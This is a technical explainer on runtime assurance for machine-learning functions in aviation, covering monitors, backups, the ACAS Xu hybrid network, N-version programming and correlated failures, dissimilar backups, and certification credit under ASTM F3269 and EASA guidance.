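That works because trusted sensors can measure the aircraft's speed and its distance from the line. If a landing camera gave a wrong position, the aircraft would fly smoothly towards the wrong place, and the monitor would detect the error only if it had independent position information.

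### The last moment to switch

A state is recoverable if the backup could take over in that state and keep the aircraft safe from then on. The recoverable set contains all such states. For the taxiing aircraft, a state consists of its speed v and its distance d from the line. If the brakes can slow it at a rate b, the recoverable set is

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 10 metres per second, with braking at 2 m/s², the aircraft needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch earlier than that because the brakes don't act at once. If it checks ten times a second and the brakes take half a second to respond, the delay T can reach 0.6 seconds. During that time a faulty network might accelerate the aircraft at a rate a, say 1 m/s². The monitor therefore has to switch while

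d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b),

which comes to about 34 metres.

ASTM uses "predefined bounds" for the limit that the aircraft must never cross, and "trigger threshold" for the earlier limit at which the monitor acts. Here the stop line is the predefined bound and the 34-metre point is the trigger threshold. If the aircraft crosses the stop line, the whole runtime assurance system has failed, even if the monitor raised the alarm before that.

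The threshold relies on assumptions about the backup. If a wet surface limits the backup's braking to 1 m/s², a monitor that switches at 34 metres could let the aircraft run 28 metres past the line, so it would have to switch at 62 metres instead. A designer could always use the 62-metre threshold, but a network that brakes gently at 1 m/s² would then have to start braking about 12 metres earlier, even on dry days, to keep the monitor from interrupting it.

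Recoverable sets are much harder to calculate in flight, where the state includes height, attitude, wind and often the movements of other aircraft. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes one approach for a collision-avoidance system, which uses mathematical proof to identify the positions of an intruding aircraft for which an advisory to the pilot is safe.

### From Simplex to F3269

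Runtime assurance is older than the current interest in machine learning. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In this architecture, a simple, well-assured controller protects the system from a more capable one that is harder to verify. Sha called this using "simplicity to control complexity".

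In a 2013 study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Clark and colleagues adopted the term "run time assurance" and covered how to calculate the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Two years later, Schierman and colleagues extended the architecture to several levels of control, from stabilising one aircraft to planning missions for a fleet, and allowed more than one backup.

The first edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) covered only how unmanned aircraft fly. The 2021 edition can apply to an engine or any other "larger system" that contains the complex function. ASTM still wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft but says it may suit some crewed aircraft and ground systems.

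The 2021 edition also calls for designers to work out where the protection applies. At every operating point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. Wherever either is missing, they have to develop one or prohibit operation. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the safety assessment requires for the function they protect.

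ASTM offers runtime assurance in F3269 as an alternative or addition to assurance during development. EASA does not accept mitigation as a full alternative, so a company could follow F3269 perfectly and still lack evidence that EASA wants about the network.

### Safety nets and disengagement

A safety net acts only after the main function has let a situation become dangerous. For example, a ground-collision warning system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain ahead. It reacts the same way whether a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network caused the descent. Similarly, short-term conflict alert is a ground-based system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may soon come too close.

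Disengagement is simpler still. The system removes the function's output, and the pilot has to do the task.

| Protection | What triggers it | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | The function misbehaves, or the aircraft nears the edge of the recoverable set | A backup takes control | It needs a backup that works in every permitted state |
| Safety net | A specific danger, whatever its cause | An alert or a short escape manoeuvre | Little time is left, and other dangers go undetected |
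| Disengagement | An alarm or the user's decision | The output disappears | Nothing protects the aircraft until the pilot takes over |

The categories can overlap. Some ground-collision systems take control, pull the aircraft up and then return control to the pilot, so they contain a monitor, a switch and a backup. ASTM uses such a system as an example of runtime assurance. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) cites work on another such system as "compelling evidence" that runtime assurance works in aviation.

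That evidence does not easily apply to the landing camera. A ground-collision system has to let aircraft descend to a runway, so it might not react when an aircraft is about to land thirty metres to the side of it. A pull-up is also a good response to almost any imminent collision with terrain, but there may be no single response that is safe for every perception error.

### A hybrid collision-avoidance system

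ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis, is a useful case because its designers have already calculated the right output for a dense grid of inputs. Once a second, the system takes the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory. It uses these to look up a score for each of five possible advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) and issues the one with the lowest score.

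The lookup tables take up about 4 GB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory. Other researchers had already replaced the tables with 45 small neural networks, but these don't reproduce the tables exactly. Simulation can't settle whether the differences are dangerous. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that the networks have no faulty behaviour.

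Researchers from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and other organisations combined the two. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks for most inputs and used extracts from the tables for the rest. They call these extracts a "safety net", but the term "backup table" is clearer here because the extracts take over before any danger arises. The method works as follows:

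1. The developers train the networks on the whole of the tables. They encourage overfitting, which developers normally avoid, because the aim is to reproduce known values.
2. They divide the possible inputs into boxes, with neighbouring table entries at the corners.
3. For each box, they try to prove that every advisory the network can give anywhere inside it is one that the tables allow there.
4. If they can't prove this, they add the box to the backup table.
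5. In flight, a check module determines which box the current input falls in. It uses the backup table if the box is stored there, and the network otherwise.

The developers did the proofs in two stages. A fast tool called DeepPoly slightly overestimates the set of possible network outputs for each box. If every output in that set is acceptable, the box passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes. Two slower and more exact tools, Reluplex and Planet, took 48 to 63 hours to check the undecided boxes, depending on the network design. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn.

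These times are for a reduced problem. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft at speeds that usually represent the worst case and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, or 121 times as many. At the same pace, a check that took 48 hours would take about eight months.

The backup table was small. Damour and colleagues calculated about 4 kB for each of their two selected network designs, compared with 974 kB for the earlier networks. Christensen and colleagues later gave different figures for the 2021 design, with tables of 162 kB and 39 kB and networks of roughly 122 MB and 218 MB. By both sets of figures, the networks take up nearly all the memory.

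The hybrid avoids the main difficulty of runtime monitoring because the developers find the network's errors before flight. The check module only looks up whether the current input is in a stored box. Within the verified part of the problem, it therefore misses no departures from the tables, and the system does not issue the wrong advisory, so nobody has to show that the aircraft can recover from one.

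Damour and colleagues set out a structured certification argument of 120 elements, which depends on treating the tables as the specification. They also developed simulation tests that compare the hybrid with the original tables over whole encounters, in case matching standardised tables was not enough.

### What later work found

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built open-source versions of the hybrid for simplified horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored every point where the advisory was wrong, instead of proving properties of boxes.

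The horizontal system's networks were right at 99.65% of grid points, and the whole system took up 4.76 MiB (a MiB is about 5% more than a MB). The vertical system's networks were right at 97.77% of grid points, but that system took up 222.83 MiB, 99.4% of it for the backup table. The vertical tables have so many entries that storing even 2% of them takes a lot of memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

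Checking only grid points gives a narrower guarantee than the 2021 proofs. In flight, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so it always reproduces a table entry, but the entry may not suit the true position. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the direction by 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that changes its position by almost 800 feet. The original systems avoid such shifts by interpolating between entries.

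Christensen and colleagues argue that "even the poorest-performing configuration remains certifiable", because the backup table corrects every error. This follows if certification requires only agreement with the original tables at the grid points. But a network that was wrong half the time would still need half of the original table entries on board. More seriously, the method needs the right answer for every input in advance. Nobody has such a table for camera images, so the method could not protect the runway-finding network.

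Even for ACAS Xu, reproducing the tables may not be enough. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) checked the tables against ten properties that the Reluplex work had proposed for the networks, and four of them failed in at least one table. A hybrid that reproduced the tables perfectly would fail in the same places. Either the tables contain undesirable advisories or some of the properties describe safe behaviour poorly, and someone has to decide which before treating the tables as the specification.

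Boniol and colleagues also question whether the system needs neural networks. They tested five of the original 45 networks against the tables. The networks agreed with 92% to 99% of "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of entries that call for a turn, so their high overall accuracy obscured poor performance in the states where the advisory matters most.

Their alternative is a binary decision diagram, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and stores any repeated sequence of questions only once. It reproduces the advisories in each table exactly and needs only 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original. They estimate that networks with a backup table need 65 MB or more. However, the diagrams store only the chosen advisory and not the costs, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

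For encounters with a single intruder, the exact diagrams seem clearly better than the hybrid. They are smaller than the hybrids built so far for this system's full tables, and they contain no network that needs assurance.

### Architectures compared

Fenn and colleagues assessed how well common aviation architectures work when one part uses machine learning. The table gives their main concern about each.

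| Architecture | How it works | Problem with machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The network works alone | Engineers have no accepted way to determine its failure rate |
| Function with monitor | A monitor blocks or flags bad output | Simple range checks may not show that an output is safe, and the function is lost after an alarm |
| Function with backup | The function detects its own failure and hands over | Networks have little ability to diagnose their own errors |
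| Runtime assurance | A trusted monitor, switch and backup surround the function | The monitor may not detect every failure in all conditions |
| Value overriding | Software replaces an uncertain value with a worst-case one | It does nothing when the network is confident and wrong |
| Function modification | Software adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | It can't help with an object that the network missed |
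| Input partitioning | Software sends each input to either a network or a conventional channel | Every channel needs full assurance |

The ACAS Xu hybrid belongs in the last row. Fenn and colleagues point out that only one of its channels can give the right answer for a given input, so the other does not protect against its failure. Externally, the hybrid behaves as a single channel, and the network must meet the full assurance requirement. They conclude that the hybrid's main benefit may be saving memory and power rather than improving safety. That seems right, although the offline proofs are much stronger evidence than most networks have.

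They also warn about where designers draw the boundary around the untrusted function. In the landing system, conventional software shrinks each camera image before the network receives it. If the monitor uses the same smaller image for convenience, and the shrinking software has only the network's lower assurance level, an error in that software could corrupt the monitor's input as well. The designer would have to develop the software to the monitor's assurance level, or give the monitor the original image and a separate trusted way of processing it. The same applies to any processing after the network that the monitor relies on.

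The rule for switching can have a similar weakness. Developers usually learn where a network performs badly while they are developing it, and that process may be less rigorous than the monitor's development. If they find that the network performs badly in snow but miss the same problem at dusk, they may build a monitor that switches to the backup only in snow. That monitor would leave the network in control at dusk, even if the monitor's software had no errors.

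### When the fallback is dangerous

An aeroplane in flight cannot stop the way a car often can at the roadside, and some failures leave it with no safe option. In the drone study described earlier, the fallback was to cut the motors and open a parachute. On average, the untrusted network was much safer than this fallback. Guerin and colleagues found that flying to the network's first choice of landing place, without any monitor, lowered the hazard score by an average of 0.50 compared with parachuting down on the spot.

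In such cases, whether to switch depends on how often alarms are correct. Suppose an unsafe landing place has a hazard score of 1, a good one 0.1 and the parachute 0.6. If a share r of alarms is correct, ignoring an alarm gives an expected score of

r + 0.1(1 − r),

which exceeds 0.6 only when r is above about 0.56. If ten out of eleven alarms are false, as in the earlier example of rare errors, ignoring an alarm gives a score of 0.18. Obeying every alarm would more than triple the expected hazard.

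The drone should still heed its monitor, since it can check other landing places before it resorts to the parachute. But the designer can't assume that switching to a backup is always the cautious choice.

### A backup with lower performance

Nagarajan and colleagues accept that a backup may perform worse than the function it replaces, as long as the backup is safe everywhere that function operates. This condition can remove much of the benefit of the new technology. For example, if the landing camera's backup is a radio landing aid, the company can claim protection only at airfields that have one, where the camera is least useful.

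A go-around is a better backup because it needs no equipment on the ground, but it is only temporary. The aircraft still has to land, so the crew needs enough fuel to reach an airfield where they can land without the camera. Frequent go-arounds triggered by the camera would also use up fuel and add to traffic, so it matters how often the backup takes over as well as whether it works.

### Switching back and forth

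ASTM lets the monitor return control to the complex function once it is behaving acceptably. This can cause chattering, where the system switches repeatedly between the function and its backup. In the taxi example, suppose the network holds a speed of 10 metres per second until the backup brakes take effect. By the time the aircraft has slowed to about 3.3 metres per second, six metres from the line, it is back within the monitor's limit. If the monitor then returns control to the network while it is still commanding acceleration, the aircraft will exceed the limit again almost immediately, and would lurch towards the line.

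Chattering is more dangerous in flight. If the camera and the backup give positions ten metres apart, each switch could make the autopilot turn towards a different line. Switching between two controllers can also cause growing oscillations, even if each is stable on its own.

The usual remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning to the camera guidance than for switching away from it. The monitor could require the guidance to perform acceptably for several seconds, with a wider safety margin, before switching back. For a landing, it would probably be better not to return control until the next approach. A false alarm would then leave the crew without camera guidance for one landing, which seems acceptable when the approach has only a minute or two left.

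### Too little time and a surprised pilot

Close to the ground, the recoverable set can shrink until no backup works. For example, an aircraft descending at 3.5 m/s that can reduce its descent rate by 1 m/s every second once it starts a go-around needs about 6 metres of height to stop descending. It also loses height before the go-around begins. The delays in the table are assumptions for illustration.

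| Who starts the go-around | Delay after the error | Total height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup | 1 second | 10 metres (32 feet) |
| Alert pilot | 3 seconds | 17 metres (55 feet) |
| Surprised pilot | 8 seconds | 34 metres (112 feet) |

If the error happens lower than this, the aircraft will touch the ground before it climbs. Touching down may be harmless on the runway, but the guidance error could have put the aircraft thirty metres to the side. A better backup can't solve the problem below about 32 feet, so the company would have to make dangerous errors rare enough without a backup, or require the pilot to see the runway and land visually from a greater height.

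The aircraft also loses height while the system waits for several bad scores in a row before raising an alarm. A delay of 0.3 seconds loses about a metre, which is usually worth it for fewer false alarms. Waiting five seconds for a clear trend would lose more than 17 metres.

ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function. This is often the cheapest choice because the pilot is already on board, and a pilot can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. But ASTM defines the recovery function as assured, and a person has no development assurance level, so the company would need other evidence, such as simulator trials in which ordinary crews face the failure without warning. Trials with test pilots who expect the alarm would probably underestimate reaction times.

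After disengagement, the pilot has to notice the alarm, stop following the wrong guidance, work out where the aircraft is and choose between landing and going around. Glare that disrupted the camera may also make it hard for the pilot to see the runway. Taking over gets harder as the system improves, because pilots who almost never see it fail have less practice and less reason to expect a failure.

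If an automatic go-around is available, it would usually be better for the system to start the climb immediately and hand over to the pilot at a safe height. The pilot would then have minutes rather than seconds to understand what went wrong. However, this makes the automatic go-around a critical function, because an unnecessary go-around at low height has its own risks and the pilot must be able to stop it.

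## Dissimilar backups and shared failures

A backup protects the aircraft only if it works when the main function has failed. A backup that fails on only one landing in 1,000 adds little if those are the landings into a low sun on which the runway-finding network also fails.

Two channels are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Engineers can then multiply the two probabilities, so channels that each fail once in 1,000 landings would fail together once in a million landings. A common-mode failure occurs when one cause, such as dirt on a shared lens, makes two or more channels fail at once.

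A dissimilar backup is a second means of doing the task, built differently so that it should not fail on the same inputs. EASA says the requirements for a protection may include independence from the AI/ML constituent. Independence depends on how the two channels fail, so using a different design team or programming language does not establish it.

Dissimilar channels can still have a weakness in the parts they share. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention an October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data. That software had no dissimilar backup. Channels that take their data from one such filter all receive the same bad values, however different they are otherwise.

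### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

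Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. For each input the program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result differed from that of a carefully checked reference program. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

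Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

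Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, and some programmers checked the angle at one of the points but forgot that it can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students had worked separately, from a specification that Knight and Leveson thought was clear, but had found the same part of the geometry hard.

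### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, an originator of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment reflected poor development. They said the programs were small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

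Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were an entry condition for the experiment, and that the students had already tested their programs themselves. They added that the programs failed much less often than those in an earlier experiment by the critics, where the average failure rate was 0.27, and that both sides had used small programs.

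Their best argument is that programs don't need identical faults to fail on the same input. Quite different faults can cause such shared failures, which matter because a voter compares outputs. The study of six programs had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test this, and it also found that the failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the NASA team.

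The criticism about scale still has some merit, because nobody in this dispute had tested a large program written by professionals. But it doesn't support a claim of independence without evidence that larger projects avoid shared failures.

Redundancy was still worthwhile in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Voting among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. The published failure counts imply that the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

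*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used the original specification with a mix of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests. At least two failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

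Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered free of such problems. This disagreement matters for machine learning because a dataset partly serves as a specification, and two networks trained on the same data will share its gaps.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs written separately can fail together. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that get it wrong, which measures how difficult the input is. Then:

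1. A randomly chosen program fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs in service, this gives the overall failure probability, p = E[θ].
2. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of joint failure is E[θ²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p².

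Rearranging the last line gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which is unlikely. Separately developed programs fail independently only in that case. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and two programs fail together, on average, with a probability greater than p².

Suppose that all failures fall on 1% of inputs, and that each program fails on each of those with probability 0.1. The overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so independence predicts joint failure with probability 10⁻⁶. The true figure is

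0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴,

which is 100 times higher. When the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the target for the whole system is 10⁻⁹. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed under the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs. They had no data on real distributions of difficulty, so they chose theirs for illustration. If more than half of all possible versions get an input wrong, adding versions to a majority vote makes the system more likely to fail on that input.

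The formula changes if the channels use different methods, because each method then has its own hard inputs. Littlewood and Rushby give the more general version, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, if the second channel's hard 1% did not overlap with the first's, the two would never fail together. A designer should therefore look for a backup whose hard inputs differ from the first channel's, even if the backup fails somewhat more often.

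To show by testing, with 99% confidence, that joint failures occur on fewer than one approach in a million, the company would need about 4.6 million independent approaches without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that critical systems require.

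As with a monitor, an easier test is to run the backup on several hundred cases that the network is known to get wrong. The result would apply only to the kinds of failure that the company has found.

### What two networks share

A second network is an obvious choice of backup because the company already has the data, the tools and the staff. But all of these can introduce shared weaknesses:

- *Training data.* If both networks learn from a set with only forty snowy images, both may be poor in snow.
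- *Labels.* If the people who label the images mark the wrong painted line as the start of the runway, both networks learn the mistake. A test set with the same labels would score both as correct.
- *Sensors.* Glare or a dirty lens affects every network that uses the camera.
- *Gaps in the operational design domain (ODD).* Both networks would lack images of any condition that the ODD leaves out, such as wet runways that reflect the sky.
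- *Hard images.* When haze hides the far end of the runway, the image may not contain enough information for any network to locate it.

Training the second network from a different random starting point addresses none of these shared causes of failure. A different architecture might help with some hard images. Having a separate team collect and label the data for each network would help more, although both teams would probably still work from the same operational design domain (ODD).

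*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured shared errors in another vision task, answering questions about images, across 17 vision-language models. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors did not help to predict another's, and 1 would mean that both models were wrong on exactly the same questions. The average correlation was 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three models with independent errors.

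Even a much lower correlation would matter. If two networks have the same failure probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.001, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a joint failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, as in the example of the hard 1%. At a correlation of 0.53, the second network would fail in more than half the cases where the first did. The correlation for two runway detectors could be quite different, especially for rare errors, so a company would have to measure it on its own system.

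*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports positive correlations between the errors of every pair of models it compared on the same data, including image classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two text models agree when both are wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate.

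The last finding is a problem for aviation because both channels would have to be accurate. A possible explanation for the finding is that better training removes the mistakes peculiar to each model and leaves the ones that are hard to avoid. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that testing might remove unique faults more easily than common ones. If this also holds for vision networks, improving two networks would reduce their joint failures by less than their separate error rates suggest.

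Identical wrong answers matter because a system with two channels cannot settle on an answer by majority vote. It can only detect a disagreement and then do something safe. Knight and Leveson describe such a design in the Airbus A310, where two different programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land using backup procedures. Two runway-detection networks could trigger a go-around in the same way, but they would miss the error if both mistook the same taxiway for the runway.

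Voting has a similar limit when there are more channels. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. A suitable voting rule can keep the bicycle, but no rule can recover the dog, so the share of objects that at least one detector gets right is an upper limit for any combination of detectors. A company could calculate this limit before it spends money designing a voter.

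### Ranking the options

The table ranks four kinds of backup for the landing system, starting with the one that seems least likely to fail along with the network.

| Backup | What it may share with the network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: go around unless the pilot confirms the runway by 200 feet | Very little, though fog or glare can affect the pilot as well as the camera | It does not land the aircraft |
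| Different sensor: a radio landing aid with conventional software | Perhaps the power supply or runway database | It works only at equipped airfields |
| Classical algorithm: software that looks for straight runway edges in the camera image | Camera, lens and poor visibility | It may fail more often than the network |
| Second network using the same camera | All of these, plus data, labels and learned shortcuts | It needs its own learning assurance |

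The different sensor ranks above the classical algorithm because no software can find a runway that the image does not show. If the company's main worry is its dataset, the classical algorithm could be almost as good, because it would not have learned to rely on approach lights, for instance. A thermal camera with its own network would probably fall between the two, since it avoids some visibility problems but could still have the same labelling errors and ODD gaps.

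Fenn and colleagues discuss giving the monitor its own sensor to detect conditions known to degrade the network, such as low light. They also cite an objection from Jha and colleagues, who expect the main function to have better sensors and would therefore have the monitor use the same inputs. For the landing system, independence seems more important than precision, because a fairly rough position from another source is enough to reveal that the guidance is thirty metres off to one side.

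The pilot's eyesight is also a dissimilar channel, but its errors are not independent of the model's. *LAION-C* (2025) compares human and model errors on images unlike those in ordinary training sets. On its scale, 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they overlap completely. The scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so humans and models make largely different mistakes, but some images are hard for both.

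### A backup that may be perfect

A very simple channel can also help because it might have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and considered systems that pair it (channel B) with a complex channel that will sometimes fail (channel A). Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary one was simple and hard-wired.

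Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the system has to act, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. The argument is short:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B cannot fail if it is perfect, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
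4. B is either perfect or imperfect for the whole of its life. If p_A and p_B are known, learning which it is tells an engineer nothing about whether A will fail on this occasion, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is valid here because p_B does not depend on the input, although it was wrong for two ordinary programs. A hard input can make both channels more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether B contains a fault. The calculation already covers the worst possible overlap because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

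The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe without the other and the two share very little equipment. "Perfect" means that B never violates the critical safety requirements, so those requirements must be correct. Assessors must also estimate p_A and p_B, and doubt about a shared requirement could make them less confident in both.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared doubts by adding a term C, the probability of a problem common to both channels. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect:

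10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If engineers reduced both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, only better evidence about shared causes can reduce the claimed failure probability.

The least certain number is p_B. Engineers can support a low value with a formal proof, thorough analysis and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. p_B is a judgement about a single design, and no test of that design can show whether a value such as 1% was correct.

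This argument would not help if the backup were a second neural network, because a single error in testing proves that a channel is imperfect, which makes p_B equal to 1 and reduces the bound to p_A. The simple rule in the table is a much better candidate because an engineer could check every combination of height and pilot confirmation.

### Perfect software with an imperfect check

Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a monitor that watches a continuously operating function. If the function fails at a rate F per hour and the monitor is imperfect with probability p_B, the rate of undetected failures is at most

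M + F × p_B,

where M covers failures of shared equipment such as sensors. For a landing network with 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour and a monitor with a 1% chance of being imperfect, the second term is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. That is within the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure, provided that M is below 6.4 × 10⁻⁶.

But this assumes that every dangerous error violates the property that the monitor checks. The runway geometry check, for example, would accept an identical parallel runway even if its software had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby recognise this problem, and they treat the match between a property and the real danger as a matter of reliability rather than perfection because it varies from case to case.

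If a share m of dangerous errors does not violate the property, a simple correction is to replace p_B with p_B + m. If m is 10%, the rate of undetected errors in the example could reach about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the limit, even without shared equipment failures. For perception, m will often be much larger than p_B, so proving that the monitor's software is correct may address the smaller part of the risk.

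### Needless activations

A backup that can act alone can also act when nothing is wrong. In a system with two channels, either of which can trigger the safe action, a second channel reduces the number of missed dangers but adds its own needless activations. Littlewood and Rushby estimate these separately. For a monitor, the rate is at most

M₂ + F₂ × q,

where q is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause needless alarms, F₂ is the hourly rate of such alarms if it does, and M₂ covers shared equipment. If testing and analysis support values of 10⁻³ for both q and F₂, the monitor's own contribution is 10⁻⁶ per hour. They then multiply the rates of missed dangers and needless alarms by the cost of each, and add the results to get the total risk.

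The calculation covers faults in the monitor but not a poor choice of what to check. American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous such a choice can be. In May 1997, the crew of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the main flight displays for a while.

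Suppressing needless alarms can create a shared failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to disregard its signal unless both fuel computers had failed.

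Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had better data than the separate device. The condition made the backup warning depend on the aircraft correctly recognising that the main system had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have given a warning much earlier in the flight and would probably cause few false alarms.

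## When a protection earns a lower assurance level

Certification credit is a reduction in the required evidence or assurance level that an authority grants for a protection. A company that pays for a monitor and a backup will usually want this credit. In an automatic landing in fog, undetected wrong guidance would be catastrophic. The most valuable credit in that case would let the company develop the network to level C, because EASA does not yet accept machine learning at level A or B.

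### Lowering the level or covering a gap

An independent monitor can lower the assurance level that the network needs. If the company shows early in the safety assessment that a wrong output from the network cannot cause a catastrophe unless the monitor also fails, the network may need only level C. The company must still meet every objective for that level.

Safety risk mitigation (objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02) leaves the network's assurance level unchanged. The same monitor instead compensates for objectives the company has only partly met at that level, perhaps because it never tested the network with lens flare.

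A lower assurance level means less work for the applicant. In Issue 02 of the concept paper, EASA sorts the objectives at each level into those the applicant should satisfy, those it should satisfy "with independence" (roughly, with a check by someone other than the developer), and those it may skip. Mitigation covers only the particular gaps the applicant has identified, so it gives no such general relief.

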